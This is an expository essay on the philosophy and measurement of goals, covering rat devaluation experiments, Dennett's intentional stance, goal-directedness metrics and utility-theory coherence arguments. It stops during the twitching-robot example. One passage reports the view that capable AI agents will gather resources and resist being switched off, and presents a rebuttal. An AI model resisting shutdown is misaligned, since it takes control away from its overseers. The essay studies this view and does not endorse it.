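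Pineda-Oliva goes further and says that the man does want to turn radios on. People do some things for their own sake, such as following a bird's flight with their eyes, and these always look a little odd when we ask what they are for. In Pineda-Oliva's variation on the case, the man is disposed to be in noisy places. In a quiet room he turns on the radio, opens the window to let in the traffic noise, or sings. Nobody would hesitate to say that he wants noise. If the man with the radios protests that he hates turning them on, he may be like an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it, and who says she detests it while taking it.

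The noisy version is persuasive, but it changes more than Pineda-Oliva acknowledges. The new man has several means to one end and switches between them. Quinn's man might be like that too. Suppose a radio's switch is broken. If he looks for a screwdriver, it seems right to say that he has a goal, whatever we think about his reasons, but if he presses the broken switch and moves on, he is closer to having a habit. Quinn asked whether the man's state *justifies* what he does, and it may not in either case.

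### Whether the object is a proposition

All these definitions are of desiring *that p*, so they treat a desire for tea as an attitude to a proposition, such as that one drinks some tea soon. The philosopher Peter Carruthers disagrees. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he argues that to want something is to represent it in a way that already includes some pleasure. When somebody considers having tea, brain networks that assess value respond to the idea with some degree of pleasure, which becomes part of how she represents the tea. Because a degree of pleasure is a quantity, like loudness, and not a proposition, he concludes that desires are not attitudes to propositions.

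Carruthers also concludes that a desire, like a belief, can be correct or incorrect. On this account, pleasure carries information about what is good for survival and reproduction, though the person doesn't have to think of it that way. Carruthers therefore departs from the usual view of direction of fit, holding that the world is supposed to match the intentions we form from our desires rather than the desires themselves.

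Neither conclusion seems to threaten the idea that desires have satisfaction conditions. Beliefs also come in degrees, and somebody who is 70 per cent sure that it will rain still believes something that can be true or false. A desire could likewise combine a quantity with a proposition. As for correctness, a smoker's craving may misrepresent what is good for her, but there is still a fact about what would satisfy it. Carruthers's account does make it easier to attribute desires to animals and infants, since a baby can more easily have an image of milk with pleasure attached than a thought about milk.

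### Lever-pressing rats

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts because of a represented outcome. A hungry rat that presses a lever and gets food will press it more often. The rat may press because it has learned that pressing brings food and it wants the food. Or the food may have strengthened a direct link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that the rat now presses without any thought of food. Watching it press won't show which explanation is right.

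Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), separated the two by making rats averse to a food. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. They then let some rats eat the food they had worked for and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill and gave them an aversion to that food. They gave the other rats an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let all the rats press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything.

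The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the others. Illness alone can't explain this, because both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now led to nasty food, because the lever delivered no food. A direct link between lever and movement would have been the same in both groups, so it can't explain the difference either. The rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now bad. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. They call an action goal-directed if the animal does it less after the outcome is devalued, and a habit if it doesn't.

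Later experiments showed how specifically rats can represent the outcome of an action. Rats that have learned to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar solution press mainly the sugar lever after eating their fill of pellets. Thirsty rats can even distinguish actions whose outcomes differ only in an incidental flavour. They favour an action less if the flavour it produces has been followed by illness, and more if that flavour has been paired with sugar.

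The psychologist Bernard Balleine found that hunger alone does not change what a rat will work for. He trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food that was new to them, then tested them when they were hungry. They pressed no faster unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry. A rat apparently has to eat a food while hungry to learn how good it is in that state. Hunger therefore affects which foods a rat comes to want, but it is not itself a desire for a particular food.

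Training can also turn a goal-directed action into a habit. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. The overtrained rats kept pressing even though they would no longer eat the food. By Wright's formula they may still have been pressing for the sake of food, because they pressed as a result of having got food that way before. On an inner-state account they were not, because a desire for the food was no longer causing them to press. But overtraining does not always have this effect. In 2010 Kosaki and Dickinson found that rats trained with two actions and two different foods remained sensitive to devaluation after long training, while rats trained with only one action did not.

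### Habits in people

The effect of overtraining has been much harder to reproduce in humans. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported it in 2009. They had people press buttons for two snacks and then eat one until they no longer wanted it. After one day of training, people pressed less for the snack they were tired of. After three days of training, they kept pressing for it.

In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which they failed to produce habits through extended training. Four laboratories then ran a joint study with a plan registered in advance, which Eva Pool and colleagues published in 2022, and found no overall effect of the amount of training. In an exploratory analysis, people with little stress seemed to become more habitual with practice, while people under more stress seemed habitual from the start. This pattern needs checking because the study was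 not designed to test it.

People probably do have habits but override them when they notice that the habits no longer make sense. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise pressing particular keys in response to symbols for several days, then changed which keys were correct for some of the symbols. People often pressed the old key when they had to answer within a fraction of a second, but pressed the new one when they had a little more time.

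Failing the test doesn't prove that somebody is acting from habit, either. A person who is full of crisps may keep pressing the button for them because she thinks the experimenter expects it. She then has a goal, but not the one the experiment was designed to test. Passing is better evidence, because it is hard to see how a change in an outcome's value could alter an action in advance unless something in the animal connected the two.

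### Inside a machine

On an inner-state account, a machine wants something only if it represents a target, has some model of what leads to what, and acts as it does because of the two together. A car's satellite navigation system meets the first two conditions, since it stores a destination and a map and works out a route. But if the driver ignores it, the route has no effect on where the car goes. A self-driving car that steers by the same route meets all three. A thermostat has a setting that affects what it does, but no model of what leads to what. If the heater breaks, nothing in the thermostat represents closing a window as another way to warm the room.

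The devaluation test also applies to machines, such as the robot that learned to pass up a crumb and open the door to the lever. After long training, its estimates of future reward are 10 for the lever, 9 for the door and 1 for the crumb. Engineers cut the lever's reward to 0, start the robot behind the door and let it press the lever until its estimate for the lever has fallen to about 0. Then they put the robot back in front of the door.

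The robot opens the door because its estimate for the door is still 9. If each adjustment removes half of the error, the estimate falls to 4.5, then 2.25, 1.125 and 0.56, so the robot opens the door four times before it turns to the crumb. A machine that stored where each action led and what each result was worth would take the crumb at once. The first robot opens the door because of where that used to lead, without representing anything behind it. By this test it has a habit, although on Butlin's historical account it has a goal of its own.

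The causal link is the hardest of the three to establish. List requires an agent's beliefs and desires to be "difference-making causes" of its actions, which roughly means that the agent would have acted differently if its beliefs and desires had been different. Finding a state that matches the target does not establish this. A language model might produce the sentence "I am trying to pass the tests", or have an internal pattern that a researcher's probe can read as "pass the tests", without either affecting how it edits the program.

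To test whether an inner state functions as a desire, an experimenter has to change it and see what the agent does. Not every effect is evidence of a desire. If engineers change the destination stored in a self-driving car and the car merely swerves, they have found a cause of its steering but not a goal. If the car drives to the new destination, and takes another road when they mark a bridge on its route as closed, then the stored destination functions as a desire.

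## Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

Someone playing chess against a computer can anticipate many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its training or inner workings. Daniel Dennett thought that having desires is just being predictable in this way. On his view, a system has a goal if the best explanation of its behaviour includes that goal.

### Three stances

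Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and developed it in *True Believers* (1981), where he distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's materials, as when a cook expects a forgotten pot to boil dry. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. To predict what the clock would do if it were pumped full of liquid helium, though, we would have to return to the physical stance.

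From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, in three steps:

1. Work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has had the chance to learn.
2. Work out what it ought to want. For a person this includes food, comfort, survival and freedom from pain, along with whatever she thinks is a means to them.
3. Predict that it will act to further those goals in the light of those beliefs.

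In one of Dennett's examples, an eavesdropper hears Mrs Gardner agree on the telephone that the caller will come home early, bring the boss to dinner and pick up some wine. The eavesdropper can predict that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. To predict this from physics, somebody would have to follow the car through every junction on the way. The intentional stance is less good at predicting details, such as what the caller will say in the wine shop. In chess, it usually narrows the legal moves to a handful rather than to one.

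Dennett claimed that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system "whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. On this view, a system's desires are those it has under the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour. Each desire may also correspond to something in the brain, as if written in an inner language. Dennett thought some version of this theory would probably prove correct, but that the stance's success doesn't depend on it.

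Donald Davidson and David Lewis held related views. Davidson thought that an interpreter has to work out what a speaker believes, wants and means together, on the assumption that the speaker is largely rational. Lewis asked how the physical facts about a man could settle what he believes and wants, and he too looked for the interpretation that makes the man most reasonable. But Lewis also took desires to be inner states that cause behaviour, so he belongs partly with the theorists who define goals as such states.

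### Lecterns and thermostats

Almost anything looks rational if we choose its beliefs and desires to fit its behaviour. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We then predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett replies that this adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern wouldn't move, and we made up a desire to match.

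Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but thinks they have hardly any content. The same device, connected to other equipment, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the device makes its setting a desire about heat. Suppose engineers give it a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. The more they add, the fewer other jobs the device could do, and the more specific its beliefs and desires become. Dennett sees no point in this process at which real desires replace pretend ones.

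*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is more cautious. It studies systems that we can treat *as if* they were agents, and argues that we shouldn't ignore thermostats, even if the sceptics are right that thermostats lack some important property.

A problem with Dennett's reply about the lectern is that it relies on what we already knew, which varies from person to person. Someone who had never noticed gravity could make new and useful predictions by supposing that the marble wants to be at the bottom. If that person's ignorance were enough to give the marble a goal, whether something has a goal would depend on who is observing it.

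### Real patterns

The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this objection by imagining Martians so good at physics that they understand us as well as engineers understand thermostats. They can predict everything that happens on Wall Street, particle by particle, without attributing a desire to anybody. It seems to follow that from their point of view we have no desires.

Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something. They could predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes when he dials to order 500 shares in General Motors. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and the Martians wouldn't see what these ways have in common. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

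In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For example, a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots in each row alternate ten black and ten white, with nine stray dots in total, a shorter message can reproduce the whole picture. It needs only the rule and 90 bits for the exceptions, because ten bits are enough to identify one dot out of 900. On this test, the patterns in the data don't depend on who is looking, though people differ in which ones they notice.

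This makes patterns objective, but it doesn't exclude the lectern, since "it never moves" is a very short description of what a lectern does. The test shows that the behaviour has some pattern. To show that it is a pattern of wanting, we also need to compare the goal-based description with competing descriptions.

Dennett accepted that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. Suppose Jones and Brown attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Brown expects her to order steak, and Jones expects lobster. Each is sometimes wrong and treats the errors as noise, and in the long run they predict her equally well. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which use different numbers for the same temperatures. Dennett, however, thought Jones and Brown really do disagree, even about what Ella will do next, and that there may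 be no deeper fact about which of them has found her true desires.

Some philosophers wanted beliefs and desires to be more real than this. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote an earlier passage in which Dennett sketched a consensus that strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, although we can't manage without talking about them. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) keeps the general approach but asks how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to interpret the system that way. This test would count against an interpretation that needed a new excuse for every action that didn't fit.

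### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the American philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that behaves as if it had a mind but doesn't seem to have one. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour, so Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can respond sensibly to anything the judge types.

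Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also applies to goals. Suppose the programmers' Aunt Bertha badly wants the judge to visit her. Whatever he types, the machine's replies steer the conversation toward a visit. The best way to predict them is to assume that the machine wants him to come, so on Dennett's account it does want this, even though all it does is match strings.

One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If the judge had only ten things to say at each of 100 turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett emphasises that small increases in what a system can do tend to make its design enormously more complex, and that brains must have some compact way around this. So anything we meet that talks like Aunt Bertha probably works differently. This is a good reason to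 trust the intentional stance in practice, but Dennett's claim was about what having desires consists in, and a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to that claim.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not of its inner processes, shows that it is unintelligent. But Block thinks the example doesn't depend on conversation. If a robot's senses can register only finitely many inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for every sequence of inputs.

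Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant only because the grandmasters thought of them. The machine's replies lead towards a visit because its programmers foresaw each conversation and chose replies that would lead there. If "the best explanation" means the best account of why the replies occur, and not just the best way to predict them, Aunt Bertha's machine does not want a visit. This seems right, but it means we have to ask how the behaviour comes about to settle whether the machine has the desire.

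### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares rival descriptions of behaviour by calculation. In the paper, a triangle moves up, down, left or right in a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. On the "device" hypothesis, it follows a rule that determines its next move from its last move and what is in front of it. It might face any of six things after any of four last moves, so a rule has to cover 24 situations, and there are 4²⁴ such rules, nearly 300 trillion. On the "agent" hypothesis, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best move towards it, but occasionally makes a mistake.

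Each hypothesis is an average over many possibilities, either all the rules or all the goals, with varying amounts of error. The two start with equal probability. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

The figures below are the negative natural logarithms of P(moves | device) and P(moves | agent), so a lower figure means a better explanation.

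| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

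The direct trip to the magenta balloon was about 940 times as probable on the agent hypothesis as on the device hypothesis. The slow trip to the blue balloon still favoured the agent hypothesis, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple rule would have led there. For the triangle that changed direction, Orseau and colleagues had to allow the agent to change its goal. Without that, the agent hypothesis's figure was 92.1, and the comparison would have favoured the device hypothesis.

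The result for random movement is less informative than it looks. A hypothesis that gave each of the four moves an equal chance would have scored 138.6, better than either of the two hypotheses tested. Bayes' rule gave the device hypothesis a probability of 92 per cent only because there was no third option.

Results also depend on which goals the observer considers. The wall-following triangle was classified as a device partly because the only goals considered were balloons. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. They also discuss giving simpler descriptions a higher prior probability, but how much simpler an agent looks depends on what the observer can assume without adding complexity. If planning adds none, nearly everything may look like an agent, and they suggest penalising agents to compensate. They accept this dependence and call their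 definition of agency relative. They consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) doubts that anyone could separate agents from non-agents even in principle, because there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent. The experiment gives this doubt some support. The experimenters could make the triangle follow any list of moves, so a triangle that was only carrying out a list could score as an agent, much like Block's machine. The method classifies stretches of behaviour, so we need further evidence to conclude anything about what produced them.

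### A measure of goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues give the probability that a system is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to a given goal. They do this by comparing how well we can predict the behaviour if we assume the system has that goal with how well we can predict it by guessing at random.

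To do this, they need to know what somebody with a certain utility function would do. They don't want to assume perfect choices, because people who often fail still have goals. So for each level of expected utility that a system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. For a single decision, the resulting policies all have the "softmax" form

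π_β(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U | d′, s]),

where s is the situation, d is a possible move, E[U | d, s] is the move's expected utility, and the sum runs over all the moves d′. The number β says how strongly the system favours better moves. If β is 0, every move is equally likely. As β grows, the best move becomes almost certain, and a negative β favours worse moves.

The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, comes from the value of β that predicts the system best. If there are n moves, it is

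max over β of the average of [ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)],

where the average is over what the system actually does. For a series of decisions, the gains add up, and the expected utilities have to allow for later choices. Because the logarithms are natural ones, the unit is the nat.

Suppose that a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal chances, and can move either way. It goes towards the cheese 9 times in 10. Let getting the cheese have a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. The softmax policy then goes towards the cheese with probability

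e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

which is 0.9 when β is ln 3, or about 1.10. That is the best value, since predicting 0.9 for something that happens 9 times in 10 works better than predicting any other figure. The average logarithm is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325,

compared with ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693 for random guessing. The gain is about 0.37 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible with two moves, and one that does so 8 times in 10 scores 0.19.

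Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same policy. A mouse that always turns right, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for the goal of reaching the cheese. A mouse that avoids the cheese 9 times in 10 scores 0.37, the same as one that reaches it 9 times in 10, because a negative β predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such a mouse's score could be given a minus sign.

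They also prove that a system scores 0 for anything it can't affect. If no move changes the expected utility, all the exponentials in the formula are equal, so the softmax policy is uniformly random whatever β is. Assuming the goal then predicts the system's moves no better than guessing. A constant utility function scores 0 for the same reason.

However, this measure can also give the marble a high score. If we treat its direction as a choice between rolling towards the bottom and rolling away from it, and give being at the bottom a higher utility, the marble gets the full 0.69 because it always rolls towards the bottom. Orseau and colleagues could compare the goal with a simple mechanical rule, but this measure compares it only with random guessing, which almost any regular behaviour can beat. A high score is evidence that the behaviour is not accidental with respect to some outcome, but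 it doesn't rule out a simpler explanation such as gravity.

The choice of softmax also affects the score. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without going over a cliff. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for the programmed reward. A policy that moved at random about a tenth of the time, but was otherwise optimal, scored only 2.4 for that reward, although it scored 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function their search found. A likely reason is that softmax agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas random moves are just as common beside the cliff as elsewhere. An agent that sometimes moves at random can therefore look much less goal-directed than it is.

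### No cheese, a stone, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that this measure and others like it cannot do what people want them to do. They offer four variations on the mouse example.

In the first, there is no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good for getting it. Rajcic and Søgaard say that wandering at random therefore becomes indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that any agent counts as directed towards anything it can't influence. The measure already avoids this result, since every such agent scores 0. They acknowledge the proof of this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. The behaviours do score the same, but a score of 0 means that none of them is directed towards the cheese, even when no higher score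 is possible.

A better objection to the same case is Scheffler's problem of the missing goal-object. A mouse that wrongly expects to find cheese in an empty house also scores 0, because the formula takes its probabilities from the actual house and, unlike Dennett's intentional stance, does not separately represent what the mouse believes. The remedy is again to test the mouse in houses with cheese, where it gets a positive score if it tends to find some. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may mean only a lack of evidence.

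The second case replaces the mouse with a stone that wants cheese but can't move. A system with only one possible action scores ln 1 − ln 1 = 0, whatever we suppose it wants. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the proof may already cover this case.

Next, they put the mouse near a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. They say the result depends on how we set up the problem. If the supposed goal is to end up in the black hole, both moves have the same expected utility and the score is 0. If the goal is to fall in from the left, or as late as possible, the moves differ and the score can be positive. But these are different goals, and a mouse could presumably have one without the other.

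In the fourth case, two mice can each smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. If each decision depends on the other, the causal diagram contains a loop. The measure applies only to diagrams without loops, so it can't handle the case as Rajcic and Søgaard draw it. But the loop is partly a result of how they draw the case. If the mice move at the same time, neither can respond to the other's present move, and if they respond a moment later, we can draw each moment separately. We can then treat the second mouse's observed habits as part of the first mouse's surroundings and calculate a score for the first mouse.

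This solves only part of the problem. If the second mouse moves away from the cheese as a bluff, the first mouse's best move depends on what each expects the other to do. Working out the best strategies for both quickly becomes impractical as the number of choices grows. A score based on the second mouse's current habits may also become unreliable once those habits change. MacDermott and colleagues demonstrated their method only in a small grid with one agent, and they say larger problems may be intractable.

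### How finely to specify a goal

Even if the mouse scores well for cheese, we can still ask whether it wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it wants to eat it now or keep it for later, or whether it wants only the protein. Similarly, a tennis player may want just to win, or to win by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how we can tell which of two goals a system has when one consists of several conditions and the other adds one more.

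An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows that the problem affects their measure. They enlarged the goal region in their grid from one square to as many as four, and calculated an optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four. But when they searched for whichever utility function fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36. With four goal squares, the policy headed for the nearest ones, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did, and scored higher.

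MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about means and ends. If a mouse can affect whether it gets cheese only by choosing which door to go through, it must score at least as highly for some preference about doors as it does for cheese. This is because we can give each door a utility equal to the average utility of what lies behind it, and the resulting utility function favours the same moves as the one for cheese. As long as the doors keep leading to the same places, the score can't show whether the mouse wants the cheese or just likes the door.

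As with Wright's plankton, researchers can often tell by experiment which of these goals an agent has, for instance by moving the cheese behind the other door. Some conditions will always remain untested, but this is also true of claims that nobody considers subjective. For example, a chemist can say that a powder dissolves in water without having tried every temperature.

There may also be no fact about how specific a want is. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans with no number in mind and is then asked how many. He thinks language often makes our desires more precise than they were, because we have to say something definite to get what we want. A mouse never has to say what it wants, so it would be surprising if it had a preference about every detail a philosopher can describe.

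### Whether the measure can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how a system relates to the framework someone has chosen for describing it.

MacDermott and colleagues agree that the score depends heavily on the choice of framework. If the outcomes are the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score, so they see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces. If the observer leaves out the outcome the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

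But something can be relative without being subjective. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and people who agree on which they mean will measure the same speed. Once two observers agree on the moves, the outcomes, the utility function and the range of situations, they will both get 0.37 for the mouse. Some of these choices are also better than others. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 for cheese. If the cheese is on the left half the time, the score drops to 0. An observer who thought the mouse wanted cheese has then learned something about the mouse, not just about the framework.

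So the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that no single number measures a system's goal-directedness, and that there may sometimes be no fact about which of two goals it has, as Dennett allowed in Ella's case. It doesn't follow that every attribution of a goal is as good as any other.

Rajcic and Søgaard are no more hopeful about looking inside a system for its goals. They discuss *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, in which Xu and Rivera count a policy as goal-directed if it is close to optimal for many reward functions that give reward only rarely. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera also train a classifier to detect goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. In their own test, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task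 it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they infer that goals are not directly encoded in the weights. But if the two tasks have different solutions, we can find out which one a network learned by giving it examples of both, so the weights do contain the information, in a form that this classifier couldn't use.

They recommend studying AI systems in realistic simulations instead, and looking for features such as persistence without first defining a goal. Realistic tests would help, since a goal that predicts behaviour in one small grid may fail elsewhere. But an observer needs some idea of the goal before they can recognise persistence, which is also a difficulty for Nagel's account. If a mouse leaves a blocked passage and tries another, it has persisted if it was looking for cheese, but given up if it was trying to get through the first one.

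## What a utility function shows about an agent, and what it does not

MacDermott and colleagues had to write down a utility function for cheese before they could score a mouse for wanting it. Many economists and AI researchers hold that any rational agent acts as though it had a utility function of its own. They rely on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and on stories about people who lose money because their preferences violate its assumptions.

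### Four axioms and a theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, such as a 60 per cent chance of tea and a 40 per cent chance of no drink. A certain coffee also counts as a lottery. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four axioms, which in words are:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
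- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

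According to the theorem, an agent's preferences obey these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Suppose Nora prefers tea to coffee and coffee to no drink. A friend offers her either coffee for sure or a gamble that gives her tea with probability p and otherwise no drink. She takes the gamble if p is 0.99 and the coffee if p is 0.01. The axioms imply that she is indifferent at some value in between, say 0.6. If we give tea a utility of 10 and no drink a utility of 0, coffee must have a utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

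We can now predict choices Nora has never faced. One café is equally likely to serve her tea or coffee, and another has a 75 per cent chance of serving tea and otherwise serves nothing. The expected utilities are 8 and 7.5, so she should choose the first café. The axioms give the same answer without any utilities. Nora is indifferent between a coffee and a 60 per cent chance of tea, so the independence axiom lets us replace the coffee at the first café with that chance. The first café then offers tea with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is higher than the second café's 0.75. *On The Independence Axiom* notes that an agent without this axiom could still rank every option consistently, but would not have to weight utilities by their probabilities.

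The numbers in a utility function are partly arbitrary. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that we can replace a utility function u with au + b, for any positive a, and predict the same choices. Utilities of 25, 17 and 5 would describe Nora as well as 10, 6 and 0 do. So the 10 doesn't measure how intensely she wants tea, or whether she wants it more than her friend does. Her choices show only that the utility of coffee is 60 per cent of the way from the utility of nothing to the utility of tea.

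### What the theorem leaves open

Levine says that an agent who obeys the axioms behaves "as if" it were maximising expected utility. The theorem doesn't imply that Nora has numbers in her head or that they cause her to order tea. A friend who had memorised what to order for her in every situation would make the same choices without storing any utilities. Saying that Nora ordered tea because its utility was 10 also explains nothing, since we gave tea a 10 because she prefers it. The destination stored in a self-driving car is different, because changing it changes where the car goes.

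The theorem also takes the agent's probabilities as given, but in practice we often don't know them. In Levine's example, a delivery drone sets a pizza down in traffic. It may have the goal of putting pizzas on roads, or its map may wrongly mark the road as the customer's address. Many pairs of beliefs and goals fit the same behaviour, so without further assumptions we can't work out both from behaviour alone.

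If we already know an agent's goal, we can learn a lot about its beliefs from its choices. Suppose an AI system aims to cure patients and must choose between two treatments, each of which works on only one of two infections. Researchers vary the share of patients who have the first infection, and the system switches to the first treatment when that share passes 25 per cent. At the switching point it must expect equal numbers of cures from both treatments. If a and b are the success rates it expects, then 0.25a = 0.75b, so it believes the first treatment is three times as effective as the second. Levine reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt that generalises this method. For almost all decision problems of a certain kind, an agent that responds well enough to every local change in its surroundings reveals an approximate causal model of them. But researchers must already know the agent's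 utility function to use this method.

### A money pump with three boats

The usual defence of the axioms is that people who break them can lose money for nothing. Suppose Jack prefers a sloop to a ketch, a ketch to a yawl and a yawl to a sloop. He will always pay £50 to exchange a boat for one he prefers, and he starts with a sloop and £1,000. He gives a dealer the sloop and £50 for a yawl, then the yawl and £50 for a ketch, then the ketch and £50 for the original sloop. He now has the boat he started with and £850. If they keep trading in this way, he will have a ketch and no money after 20 exchanges.

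No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give the sloop a higher utility than the ketch, the ketch a higher utility than the yawl, and the yawl a higher utility than the sloop. Jack has also followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy, keeping the sloop and the money, was better in some respect he cares about and worse in none.

Jack might see what the dealer is up to and refuse the first exchange. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that works even on someone who knows every offer in advance. Suppose the dealer announces three offers, and says that accepting any of them ends the deal:

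1. Jack pays £50 and keeps his sloop.
2. Jack swaps the sloop for a ketch, at no charge.
3. Jack swaps the sloop for a yawl, at no charge.

If Jack refuses all three offers, he keeps the sloop for nothing. But he prefers a yawl to a sloop, so he knows he would accept the third offer if he got that far. Refusing the second would therefore leave him with a yawl, and he prefers the ketch, so he would accept the second. Refusing the first would therefore leave him with a ketch. He would rather pay £50 and have the sloop, so he pays £50 for a boat he already owns.

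Preferences can violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Jack might be indifferent between each boat in a long row and the slightly shabbier one next to it, yet prefer the first boat to the last. In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) notes that the classic pump doesn't cover such cases, and discusses the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's attempt to extend it to them using lotteries. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) later gave a money-pump argument for each of the axioms, although the one for continuity is only "almost" a money-pump argument.

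### From money pumps to capable machines

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used arguments like these to predict that a very capable agent will look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. Agents that break the axioms throw away things they value, and he argued that a very capable agent will not do this if it can easily avoid it. It might still make mistakes, but if people could spot one, a system much cleverer than they are could presumably spot it too.

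In Levine's version of the argument, an agent that trades its way around a cycle gets poorer whether or not it notices. Over time, competition may therefore favour agents that we can model as maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way.

Many writers go on to infer that such agents will have goals in the ordinary sense and will therefore gather resources and resist being switched off. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued against this further step.

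### The twitching robot

Suppose a robot only twitches left or right, depending on a coin toss at each step. After three steps, it has produced one of eight possible histories, say left, right, right. If we assign a utility of 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven, then at every step the robot made the only twitch that could still lead to a utility of 1. No agent could have done better, so by this standard the robot is an optimal agent.

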